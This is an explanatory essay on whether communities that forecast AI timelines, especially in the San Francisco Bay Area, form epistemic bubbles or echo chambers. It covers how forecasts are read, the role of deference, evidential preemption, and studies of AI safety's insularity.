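# Echo chambers, epistemic bubbles and group polarization in communities that forecast AI timelines

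## AI timelines and the charge that San Francisco is a bubble

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Most timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all human cognitive work. People in San Francisco Bay Area AI circles tend to expect AGI sooner than most other forecasters, and critics say this is because they mostly listen to one another.

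Eric Schmidt, who led Google from 2001 to 2011, jokes about a "San Francisco consensus", his term for things that only people who live in the city believe. Futurism reported that one of these beliefs is that AI smarter than all humans combined will arrive within six years. Schmidt shares much of this outlook. In the Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025), he predicts that AI will be learning on its own within four years. In *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles*, written for Fortune, Oreskovic (2026) called the city a "reality distortion field" and blamed this partly on the builders of AI models, who admit that they do not really know how the models work.

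### How to read a forecast

A careful timeline is a probability distribution over future years, which can be summarized with a median date and an 80% interval. The median date is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event has happened. The 80% interval runs from the year when the probability that it has happened reaches 10% to the year when it reaches 90%.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, provides a real example. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from early 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord sets out Kokotajlo's forecast at that time for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks":

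| Year | Chance that such AI exists by then | What the year marks |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | Start of the 80% interval |
| 2028 | 27% | Likeliest single year |
| 2030 | 50% | Median date |
| Some year after 2050 | 90% | End of the 80% interval |

The most likely year is earlier than the median because the distribution is lopsided. AI cannot arrive earlier than today, but it could be delayed for decades. A newspaper could fairly report this forecast as "2028", "2030" or "some time between next year and the 2050s", and each would give readers a different idea of what Kokotajlo thinks. Even that last range leaves a one-in-five chance that the real date falls outside it.

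Ord also divides the forecast's probability by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would ignore the other 65%.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Ord complains that many media outlets misreported it as a precise prediction. In November 2025, the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

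### What counts as AGI

Ord's own median is 2038, which differs from Kokotajlo's by eight years, but Ord is forecasting a different event. His forecast is for AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals went wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Some of the gap comes from this difference in definition and some from real disagreement, but we can't tell how much comes from each using the two medians alone.

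The same forecaster can give different dates for AGI depending on how it is defined. At the start of 2026, Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's, had a median of January 2035 for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything and early 2032 for an "automated coder". *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the automated coder milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A headline could have called either milestone "AGI", though Lifland's medians for them were three years apart.

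The gap between a forecaster's dates for different milestones depends on what they expect to happen in between. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reasons that AI able to take over AI research would soon build AI able to do everything else. Forecasters who expect that feedback loop will put the milestones close together, while those who doubt it may put them many years apart. Mowshowitz also lists other events that people have in mind when they talk about timelines, including the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome and the death of every human.

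A precise definition does not remove the difficulty. One reader of Ord's essay objected that people will argue for years over whether AI "could take over". Ord replied that a measurable threshold, such as AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, makes the forecast depend on the few jobs that are hardest for AI to replace, some of which people may reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons. Those jobs may have little to do with the dangers that make the forecast useful.

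Forecasts also rest on assumptions about policy. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the team decided that its forecasts would from then on assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. It gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much, so they would not be proved wrong if a campaign for a slowdown succeeded and AI arrived later.

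### The people and the places

A timeline community is a network of people who regularly discuss AI timelines with one another and act on them. The Bay Area community includes several overlapping groups. Staff at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build AI systems. AI safety researchers, some of whom work at those companies, study how to keep advanced AI from causing harm. Rationalists belong to a movement focused on clear reasoning and the risks of AI, and effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Members of these groups conduct much of their debate publicly, on the websites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

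They also share buildings. Constellation runs a research centre in Berkeley, across the bay from San Francisco, where visiting AI safety researchers work for three to six months and newcomers learn from senior advisers. The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025) describes Lighthaven, a gated complex around a former hotel, where rationalists regularly gather with figures from the technology industry.

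San Francisco's scene has more start-ups and more parties. In Noahpinion's *AI Techies!* (2023), the economics blogger Noah Smith described it as perhaps a few thousand mostly young people, many of them living in group houses within a few neighbourhoods. At one costume party, Smith found a room called the "Church of GPT", where guests could talk to a chatbot that played a sarcastic god with a British accent. Smith also noted that work and friendship mix closely, and that a stranger at a party may become a lifelong friend or the next investor in your company. Someone who questions the prevailing view there may therefore be speaking to a future employer.

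London is the second centre. Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, and *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* set out plans for a shared research base in the city. Several training programmes were already bringing people to London, partly because Britain's immigration requirements were easier to meet than America's.

These people do not all agree. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi interviewed for the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026, reports on many factions within San Francisco's AI scene. Still, Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, identifies a cluster of views that many people in the scene have "coalesced around": within a few years, AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and systems far more capable than any human will quickly follow and transform the world very shortly after they arrive. Williams is sceptical about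 the predicted speed and scale, but warns readers against dismissing the people who believe these predictions as charlatans.

### The other AI bubble

In the business pages, "AI bubble" usually means that investors have paid too much for AI companies and will lose their money, rather than that a community is closed to outside views. McNamee (2026), an early investor in Google and Facebook, makes both charges in *AI’s ‘existential risks’ are all hype*, dismissing the idea that rogue AI will kill us and warning that a financial bubble threatens the world economy.

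Either charge could be right without the other. The dotcom crash wiped out many internet businesses, but the internet still changed commerce. Ord's picture of a world in which transformative AI arrives in 2035 includes the possibility that a bubble has burst and put today's leading companies out of business. Conversely, AI companies could earn enough from useful software to justify their share prices while AGI stays decades off.

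A crash would nonetheless affect the argument over timelines. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses the hope that a crash would lead to soul-searching, and raises the possibility that it would damage the credibility of predictions of imminent AGI. The public might well lose confidence in those predictions. But a crash could also delay AGI by cutting off funding for chips and data centres, in which case the forecasts would have been wrong for a reason that has little to do with closed communities.

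### Doubts from the inside

Some of the most searching versions of the charge about beliefs come from within the community. In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, recalled a strong feeling a few years earlier, among effective altruists focused on humanity's long-term future, that AGI was probably close. People had seriously asked whether it made sense to start a PhD in machine learning, since it might be too late by the time they graduated. By 2020 the mood had relaxed. "I feel that something went wrong, epistemically," Garfinkel wrote, without being sure what.

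It bothered Garfinkel that so little had happened to justify the change. Apart from the fact that AGI had not arrived, there was little new evidence for longer timelines. Many of the arguments that had since changed people's minds could have been published a decade earlier, and some were. Either people had been too slow to see the old view's weaknesses, or they were wrong to adopt the new one. Garfinkel suspected that people had deferred too much, and that they had underestimated how uncertain and how optimistic the community's prominent members were.

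This is one person's memory, and Garfinkel acknowledged that it might be exaggerated. A colleague replied that it mostly did not match their experience and that they could not recall anyone seriously saying there was no time for a PhD. Another participant had heard people say so, and wondered whether it was "a Bay Area vs. Europe thing". Anyone who began such a PhD in 2017 did have time to finish it. The colleague did agree with Garfinkel about deference. They remembered people poring over cryptic remarks heard third-hand from a supposed authority, and a period when a rumor spread that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", though it was unclear which people, or how short their timelines were.

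### Deference and independent impressions

Deference means adopting a belief because someone else holds it. An independent impression is what a person would believe from the evidence and arguments alone, before giving weight to what others believe. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the concept to a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, in which a reader lamented that there was no accepted term for it.

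Suppose you are planning a new kitchen, and you estimate from the size of the room and your builder's schedule that the work will take four months. Your sister, who has done two kitchens, says seven, and you settle on six. Four months is your independent impression, and you moved to six by deferring to her. If she had instead given you an argument, explaining that nobody can measure the worktop until the cabinets are in, and you could see for yourself that this adds weeks, your independent impression would itself have changed.

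It is sensible to defer to your sister's forecast, but if you tell a neighbour "six months" and she tells the same neighbour "seven", the neighbour will think two people worked it out separately, when much of your answer was hers. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke suspected that this was happening to AI timelines on a large scale, and that everything the community knew about them came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

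In practice, deference is hard to distinguish from argument. One person who replied to Clarke pointed out that when an expert gives technical reasons for an AI timeline, listeners may think they have weighed the reasons when they have only trusted the expert. They have also heard only the reasons the expert chose to pass on.

Kokotajlo openly deferred to other researchers in the August 2026 update, when he estimated how quickly AI's usefulness to programmers was growing. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, after a correction, suggested that the extra speed AI gives them was doubling about every three and a half months. He used five months instead, partly because two researchers had the impression that growth was slower, and deferring to them lengthened his timeline.

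### True beliefs and well-formed beliefs

Someone who looks at a stopped clock at the right moment will form a true belief about the time, but they would have formed the same belief an hour later. A well-formed belief comes from a process that tracks the truth, meaning that it would probably have produced a different belief if the facts had been different. For AI timelines, the test is whether people in Berkeley would have come to expect AGI in fifty years if it were fifty years away.

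Smith's version of the charge is about how beliefs form. Smith writes in Noahpinion that ideas such as the coming replacement of most jobs may be largely true or largely false, but that they motivate people in the scene and make them feel special mostly regardless of their truth. Garfinkel applied a similar distinction to decisions. So few people were working on AI risk in 2017 that the community may have been right to put money and talent into it, but Garfinkel thought its members should still be nervous if they had made the right decisions based on badly calibrated views. A well-formed belief can also look bad afterwards. If a forecaster carefully arrives at a 20% chance of AGI by some year and AGI then arrives, the forecast was not necessarily a mistake.

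There are five main explanations of why the Bay Area's timelines are shorter:

- Relevant outside voices are missing from the community, perhaps by accident, so that it is an epistemic bubble.
- Members do hear outside voices but have learned to distrust them, so that it is an echo chamber.
- People reasonably followed a few early forecasters and ignored their own evidence, in what economists call an information cascade.
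- Discussion among people who already leaned towards an early date pushed them towards a still earlier one, an effect that psychologists call group polarization.
- Insiders know more about AI than outsiders do, or people who already expected AGI soon were the ones who chose to join.

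## The view that outside voices are missing

The mildest of these five explanations is that Bay Area forecasters rarely hear from anyone who expects AGI to take decades. This can happen without anyone being dishonest or stubborn. If the people you work with, live with and read online all expect AGI within a few years, you may never come across the best reasons for doubting it.

### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

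In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018) distinguishes two problems that people often confuse, epistemic bubbles and echo chambers. An epistemic bubble is a social structure that has "inadequate coverage through a process of exclusion by omission". Coverage is good when the people you rely on pass on the relevant facts and arguments from across the wider community.

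A social network can provide poor coverage even when every source in it is reliable. Nguyen imagines a network made up only of intelligent, trustworthy professors of aesthetics who follow opera, ballet and avant-garde art. Its members would hear all about the New York art scene, but they might miss new developments in rap, or the fact that their country was sliding into fascism.

An echo chamber is a community whose members trust one another a great deal and treat outsiders as unreliable, malicious or dishonest. To belong, a person must also accept certain core beliefs, including the ones that justify trusting insiders over outsiders.

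One community can show both problems to different degrees. An AI researcher in Berkeley might never have met an economist who studies how slowly factories adopt new machines, which is a bubble problem. The same researcher might also have learned from colleagues to ignore anything a journalist writes about AI, which is an echo chamber problem.

Bubbles usually form by accident. We choose friends because we like them, and we tend to like people who resemble us. This becomes a problem when we also rely on those friends for news. "Friends make for good parties, but poor information networks," Nguyen writes, and the warning applies to anyone who gets their AI timelines at San Francisco house parties. People also seek out sources they expect to agree with, and move to neighbourhoods full of people like themselves. Sometimes others do the filtering, as when a government censors the press or a search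 engine tailors its results to each user. This filtering is hard to correct for, because people often don't know it is happening.

### Why agreement inflates confidence

People in a bubble hear a lot of agreement, and agreement is normally a good reason to become more confident. But it should only count if it adds new evidence. Nguyen borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which someone looks through a stack of identical newspapers and treats each copy as more evidence that the headline is true.

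Agreement can be worthless as evidence even when people reached their beliefs independently. Suppose you believe that the Paleo diet is the best diet, and you trust only people who share that belief for advice about food. Their agreement gives you no further reason to believe it, because you chose them for agreeing with you.

The effect on a forecast can be large. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2032 (odds of 1 to 4), and five people tell you they expect it by then. Assume that each worked it out independently, and that such a person has an 80% chance of expecting AGI by 2032 if it is coming by then and a 40% chance if it isn't. Each of their opinions is then twice as likely if AGI is coming by 2032 as if it isn't, so each one doubles your odds. After five doublings the odds are 32 to 4, a probability of about 89%.

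Now suppose you met all five at a retreat for people who expect AGI by 2032. They would have agreed whether or not AGI was coming by then, so your odds should stay at 1 to 4, or 20%. If you forget how you met them, you will end up at 89%.

Nguyen gives weight to some agreement of this kind. If scientists in every field agree that the climate is changing, most of them will be trusting climate specialists rather than their own analysis of the data. Their agreement still counts because they have good reasons for that trust. An AI safety researcher who chooses forecasters by their track records is in the same position as those scientists, while one who chooses them because they "take AGI seriously" is closer to the Paleo dieter.

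### The exposure test

Nguyen expects that hearing the missing facts and arguments can burst an epistemic bubble, because the people in it have no particular reason to dismiss what outsiders tell them. Exposure should not break up an echo chamber, because its members already distrust outsiders. It may even strengthen their beliefs if someone has warned them to expect such criticism.

Media researchers found that American liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites and spend similar amounts of time on them, and argued that worries about both bubbles and echo chambers were overblown. Nguyen replies that such findings are evidence only against bubbles, because an echo chamber can survive any amount of contact with outsiders.

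Nguyen calls it epistemic laziness to stay in a bubble when the missing information is available. Arguments that AGI will arrive late are easy to find online, so a professional forecaster who did not know them would have little excuse.

### Separate money, training and publishing

The best argument that timeline communities are bubbles starts with their institutions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how AI safety researchers came to work largely outside universities. Government agencies had little interest in funding alignment research, which tries to make AI act in accordance with human values, so most organisations turned to donors worried about advanced AI. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism. The best known, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 for work on "navigating transformative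 AI".

Donors from the same circle fund many of the programmes that train newcomers, including MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors in the field. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard.

Once trained, researchers can publish on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, without going through a journal or conference. To join the Alignment Forum, they must earn "significant trust" from existing members. Working on alignment professionally is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. A common answer was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

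Transformer reports that some researchers in effective altruist and rationalist circles also live with, date and spend time online with only each other. Personal connections help people get hired, too. Alex Altair, who was vetting applicants for a new research team, said it is much easier to hire someone you already know than "a random person from the internet".

Most of these habits save time, and people who expect AGI soon think they have very little of it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might feel they have no time to write papers.

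Short timelines can help create the bubble that protects them from criticism. They make slow academic venues look like a waste of time, and people who leave those venues meet fewer of the academics who might have questioned the timelines. This can happen even if nobody looks down on academics. Academics also contributed, since until quite recently most of them dismissed alignment research as "very fringe", as Krueger put it.

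Researchers who study how computers process language have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside an AI model, tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. This is the kind of ignorance that a bubble should produce, because the knowledge was available but the newcomers had not come across it. However, the example concerns research methods, and a safety researcher could easily miss a paper on language processing yet know every argument for a late AGI.

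### Counting collaborations and outside checks

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the gap between research on AI safety and research on AI ethics, a field that concentrates on present-day harms such as biased software. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the set.

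About 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. Safety specialists had about 74% of their collaborations with other safety specialists, and ethics specialists had about 68% with other ethics specialists. Separation this strong almost never appeared when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the category labels. The links between the fields were also fragile, because 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of them.

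These numbers show that the two fields mostly work apart, but they are weak evidence about the timeline community. Just over half of the authors in the network had work that matched keywords from both fields, so the fields overlap more than the 83% suggests. The study excluded papers available only as preprints and did not cover forums, where that community does much of its arguing. Co-authorship also doesn't measure whether researchers read the work of opponents they never write with.

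*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to break the main result, though nine discussed their own limitations. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with a sample of only ten, the true share that cite such checks could be as high as 28%. The results suggest that alignment researchers openly discuss the limitations of their work but rarely have outsiders test it.

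### What an outside team found

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who studies AI ethics and technology in China, began studying the field of AI safety in 2022 with four colleagues at Princeton University. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they argue that people interested in effective altruism, the far future and threats to human survival have merged into a single "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

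Ahmed and colleagues asked how the community's social, intellectual and organisational practices build and sustain it. In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed explained that the team started with the FTX Future Fund, a large grant-maker that collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. The team examined four kinds of activity: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Because the team sampled institutions and practices, we cannot tell from its study what share of members know the case for longer timelines.

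The study opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and finds forums that debate the future of AI. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Ahmed and colleagues use the story to show how one community can shape a person's reading, friendships and career. A real student could follow this path to a job at an AI company without needing to read a sceptic.

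Ahmed told Overthink that the community has its own philanthropies, non-profits, think tanks and polling organisations. She is openly critical of the field, and described the institutions that took up its ideas as having fallen for "hype". The team chose to describe this community in depth and mostly leave out parallel ones, which makes it hard to judge whether AI safety is unusually closed. Particle physicists also share funders, conferences and a reading list, and few people take that as evidence that their conclusions are wrong.

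### What insiders told an interviewer

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports criticism from the field's own experts. McLean interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024, using a standard list of questions but varying the wording and allowing digressions. McLean sought a mix of opinions, backgrounds and seniority, and also chose people who were easy to reach. All 17 took the idea that AI might destroy humanity's future at least somewhat seriously. None came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential early safety organisation that many of them criticised.

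When McLean asked about the movement's mistakes, eight of the 17 said that it was too insular. They had different things in mind:

- Two thought that safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss AI ethicists.
- Two wanted more contact with academia, partly because work posted on forums gets less peer review.
- Two thought that the field's programmers and mathematicians undervalued other disciplines, such as the social sciences.
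- Two complained about off-putting jargon such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.
- Ajeya Cotra thought that some researchers, including those at MIRI, had been too secretive about their results.
- Holly Elmore suspected that the insularity was deliberate, because rationalists wanted to work only with people who saw things their way.

Eight is a minimum, because McLean counted only people who brought the subject up, and the other nine may not have discussed it. But none of these complaints is about timelines. They show that experienced insiders think their field listens to too few people, but not that it has missed good arguments for AGI arriving later. Elmore's suspicion, if correct, would also suggest something less innocent than a bubble.

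One participant in the effective altruists' online forum made the charge more directly, concluding after browsing it that some members had apparently never heard arguments from outside one narrow worldview, in which AGI is coming soon and everything else revolves around it. The writer argued that people who feel the urgency of AI risk join the field, become senior, and then fund research that fits their outlook, so newcomers absorb it too. The writer admitted to relying on general impressions. When a reader replied that people at a broader AI safety conference seemed much more cautious, the writer agreed that the charge applied only to safety researchers within effective altruism.

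### Which forecasts get repeated

A bubble can leave out messages as well as people. If a colleague tells you AGI is two years away, you will probably mention it to your housemates, but you probably won't if she says forty. You could therefore know plenty of people with long timelines and still hear mostly about short ones.

Suppose that nine forecasters have median dates of 2028, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040, 2045, 2050, 2060 and 2080. The middle forecast is 2040. If people repeat the earliest forecasts more often, so that you hear each of the first four four times and each of the others once, the middle of the 21 forecasts you hear will be 2032. That is eight years earlier, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind.

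The reception of *AI 2027* fits this pattern, since the year in the title spread much further than its authors' later medians. But this is one case, and newspapers, whose readers are mostly outside the community, did much of the repeating. This mechanism can explain why insiders have shorter timelines than everyone else only if insiders hear more of these repeated forecasts or discount them less. Both are plausible, and counting how often forum posts repeat early and late forecasts would be a first check.

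### Members do read their critics

One reply is that the community constantly discusses its critics. Transformer, which published an article on insularity, has as its main funder Coefficient Giving, the same donor that pays for much of the field. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, hosts McLean's list of the movement's mistakes. Readers on the community's forums went through that list point by point, agreeing with some criticisms and rejecting others. In a small example of the effect Nguyen expects exposure to have, one reader agreed that the field needed more contact with academia, and admitted to not really understanding how research worked until attending a major machine learning conference the year before.

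Someone also posted the abstract and introduction of Ahmed's study on LessWrong, thinking that people there would be interested. The post drew three comments. One reader could not find the main point, another suggested better formatting, and the poster explained that they had not written the paper. The critics' work had reached the community, but nobody on that page discussed whether the critics were right.

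The evidence against a bubble is better on timelines themselves. McLean found the field more divided than outsiders might think. Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, while four expected it to be quite different. Human-level AI here means AI that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human.

Two of the interviewees gave reasons familiar to sceptics. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's founder, pointed out that developers might run out of training data before language models reached human level. Daniel Filan recalled that many people had once expected general intelligence to look like AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, and wondered whether they were now making the same mistake with language models. McLean had chosen people partly for their differences of opinion, so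 the sample probably overstates how much disagreement there is. But it shows that experts in the field were discussing some of the main arguments for longer timelines by early 2024.

Other prominent members have sought out disagreement. Kokotajlo has debated Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who doubts that such scenarios are useful for thinking about AI. Ord's case for broad timelines and Garfinkel's worries about deference also came from within the community.

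The people in these examples are mostly senior researchers or keen forum users. A 22-year-old who has just finished a training programme may know the sceptics only through a mentor's two-sentence summary, so the bubble view is more plausible for newcomers than for the forecasters whose predicted dates make the news. But if newcomers mainly repeat those forecasters' dates, the newcomers' ignorance of the sceptics does not explain where the dates came from.

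### What the bubble view predicts

If the bubble view is correct, many people with short timelines probably don't know the arguments for longer ones. A researcher could test this by asking them to write the best argument that AGI will not arrive before 2050, mixing their answers with ones written by people who believe it, and seeing whether the believers can tell which are which. People in a bubble should have trouble passing as believers, and those who do worst should tend to have the shortest timelines.

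Their forecasts should also change when they hear the missing arguments, with the largest shifts among those who knew least beforehand. The arguments need to be new to the listener and reasonably strong, since a bad argument shouldn't change anyone's forecast much. The same test applies to sceptics. An economist in Chicago who has never read the case for AGI by 2030 is also in a bubble, and should move towards an earlier date after reading it.

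People can know that critics exist and still be in a bubble. Nguyen also counts it as a failure of coverage when the arguments people hear are unbalanced. Someone who has heard the case for short timelines a hundred times and the case against them once may remember the objection but not why anyone finds it convincing. Several long conversations with sceptics might help that person much more than another article by one.

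A forecast that stays put is harder to interpret, and what the forecaster does with the argument matters more than the number:

| Response to a strong argument for a later AGI | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Had not heard it, and moves to a later date | Epistemic bubble |
| Dismisses it because of who is making it | Echo chamber |
| Already knew it, can state it fairly, and answers it on its merits | Real disagreement, in which either side could be right |

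## The view that outside voices are distrusted

According to the echo chamber explanation of the Bay Area's short timelines, forecasters there have already decided not to believe the people who argue for a late AGI, so they can read every such argument and learn nothing. Evidence that they read their critics counts against an epistemic bubble, but not against this explanation.

### How a warning disarms a critic

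Beliefs often survive criticism because someone warned the believer to expect it. Endre Begby (2021) named this device in *Evidential Preemption*. A speaker makes a claim and warns listeners that they will later meet evidence against it, while suggesting that this evidence is misleading or that the speaker has already taken it into account. Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, repeats Begby's example of the television pundit Bill O'Reilly. In 2015, O'Reilly told viewers that President Obama "will tell you" that wages fell because he inherited a terrible recession. O'Reilly instead attributed the fall to machines replacing people and high business costs.

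With AI timelines, it might go like this:

1. A mentor in Berkeley tells a newcomer that AGI will probably arrive by 2035. The newcomer has good reason to trust the mentor about AI.
2. The mentor adds that machine learning professors will disagree, because they have never thought seriously about AGI.
3. The newcomer meets a professor, who disagrees.
4. The newcomer expected this, so the professor's opinion carries no news and the forecast stays where it was.
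5. The mentor's prediction about professors has come true, so the newcomer trusts the mentor a little more and the next professor a little less.

The fifth step makes an echo chamber stronger each time an outsider criticizes it. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group, and that these ghosts will call the group a cult. Every outsider who calls it a cult then confirms the teaching. In a real case, members of an online forum believed that a pizza restaurant in the United States was holding child slaves. One of them entered the restaurant with an assault rifle, found no children and surrendered to police. Other forum members decided that he was a paid actor. Nguyen has never come across a plausible echo chamber without some device like this.

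Preemption can work on sensible people. As Begby points out, if you are justified in believing what someone tells you, you are normally also justified in trusting their view of the evidence. Someone who believes their doctor's claim that a drug is safe will also assume she has considered its side effects, so they will probably believe her warning about alarming stories online. Such a warning can help a patient who can't judge the medical evidence. The same trust lets a manipulative speaker do what Begby calls "epistemic grooming".

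### One criticism, three listeners

Suppose three newcomers each think there is an 80% chance of AGI by 2035, or odds of 4 to 1. A professor tells all three that it won't arrive by then.

The first newcomer trusts professors. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a professor would make this criticism if AGI were coming by 2035, and an 80% chance if it weren't. The criticism is four times as likely if AGI isn't coming by then, so her odds that it is coming fall from 4:1 (80%) to 1:1 (50%).

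The second newcomer fully believes a mentor's warning that professors make this kind of criticism whatever the facts. He puts the chance of hearing it at 90% either way, so hearing it gives him no evidence about AGI, and his estimate stays at 80%.

The third newcomer thinks the warning has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, she has a 90% chance of hearing the criticism. If it is wrong, professors behave as the first newcomer supposes, and she has a 32% chance of hearing it (20% of the 80% of cases in which AGI is coming, plus 80% of the 20% in which it isn't). Because the criticism is nearly three times as likely if the warning is right, hearing it raises her confidence in the warning from 50% to 74%. It lowers her forecast only from 80% to 72%.

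If a second professor then independently says the same thing, the three are further apart still:

| Newcomer | Chance of AGI by 2035 at the start | After one professor | After two professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts professors | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Half believes the warning | 80% | 72% | 70% |
| Fully believes the warning | 80% | 80% | 80% |

By this point the third newcomer is 84% sure of the warning, mostly because she was already so sure about AGI. She reasons that if AGI is coming, most honest professors would see it, so there must be something wrong with the ones who don't. Preemption therefore works best on people who are already nearly convinced. If she had started with a 20% chance of AGI, the first professor would have raised her belief in the warning only from 50% to 57%.

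### Whether the warning deserves belief

All three newcomers calculated correctly but differed in how much they believed the warning. Butzer argues that being warned gives nobody a new reason to believe the warning. If you asked a stranger the time and she said it was 2 PM but warned you that someone else might say 4 PM, you would trust her answer less than a plain "2 PM".

Butzer then imagines asking a professor of constitutional law about a Supreme Court decision. If she warns you that people will disagree, you can reasonably ignore the regulars at your local bar when they do, but you could have ignored them without the warning because you already knew she was the expert. If she warns you that *other professors of constitutional law* will disagree, you learn that people as qualified as she is think she is wrong, and you should immediately become less confident. On this view, you needn't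 change your mind again when you later meet one of them, because you already gave their disagreement its full weight when you heard the warning.

Begby had already answered a similar objection from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. Kelly imagined two equal experts, Smith and Jones, each ready to warn you against the other. If a coin toss decided which of them you met first, he argued, it would be absurd to let the toss settle what you believe. Begby agreed, but thought that preemption could still work where you have good reason to trust Smith and know nothing about Jones. Butzer replies that even then Smith has told you that an apparently sincere person disagrees, which should lower your confidence at least slightly.

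A newcomer to Berkeley is often in the position Begby describes, knowing their mentor well but hardly knowing the professors. If Butzer is right, hearing that most professors disagree with the mentor should itself lengthen the newcomer's timeline, unless the newcomer has separate evidence that the mentor is the better forecaster, which few people have in their first month.

### Insiders who discount the experts

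The plainest examples of distrust concern a survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Their forecast dates for AGI shifted by decades depending on how the question was worded. In an online discussion among rationalists soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, one commenter suggested that the typical respondent hadn't thought about the question "sufficiently and/or sanely". The commenter wrote that it seemed "irresponsible" to update on such people's views "even just a small bit". The commenter's own probability of AGI within three years was close to 50%.

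This commenter had a reason for distrusting the respondents besides their late dates. If someone's answer depends heavily on how you ask, they probably haven't thought about it much. The commenter's choice of whom to trust instead is more worrying. The commenter preferred people who follow AI closely and have thought longest about AGI. Even those in this group with longer timelines tended to have medians only 10 to 20 years away. But people are more likely to spend years thinking about AGI if they expect it soon, so choosing forecasters this way will tend to produce earlier dates. The commenter partly recognized this, admitting that there was "probably a bubble effect in who I follow or talk to".

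Another participant defended the researchers by arguing that they may know very well which pieces of AGI are still missing but be hopeless at turning that knowledge into a date. Others could then ignore the date and still use the knowledge. An answer of several decades might mean that the researcher sees major gaps and has no idea how anyone would fill them. The first commenter called this a good point but doubted that the two skills are so separate. Members of a strict echo chamber would have no reason to draw this distinction, because drawing it means accepting some of what outsiders know.

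Superforecasters, generalists with proven records in forecasting tournaments, face the opposite complaint, that they can forecast but don't understand AI. Either complaint may be fair, but someone who dismisses AI researchers because they can't forecast and superforecasters because they don't understand AI can exclude nearly every outsider. The people left both study AI and forecast it, and many of them belong to the timeline community.

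The community's institutions also give extra weight to insiders' opinions, for example through the AI Alignment Forum's entry rules. But none of this shows that mentors teach newcomers to dismiss critics before meeting any, which preemption requires. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to study how training programmes and their reading lists portray sceptics.

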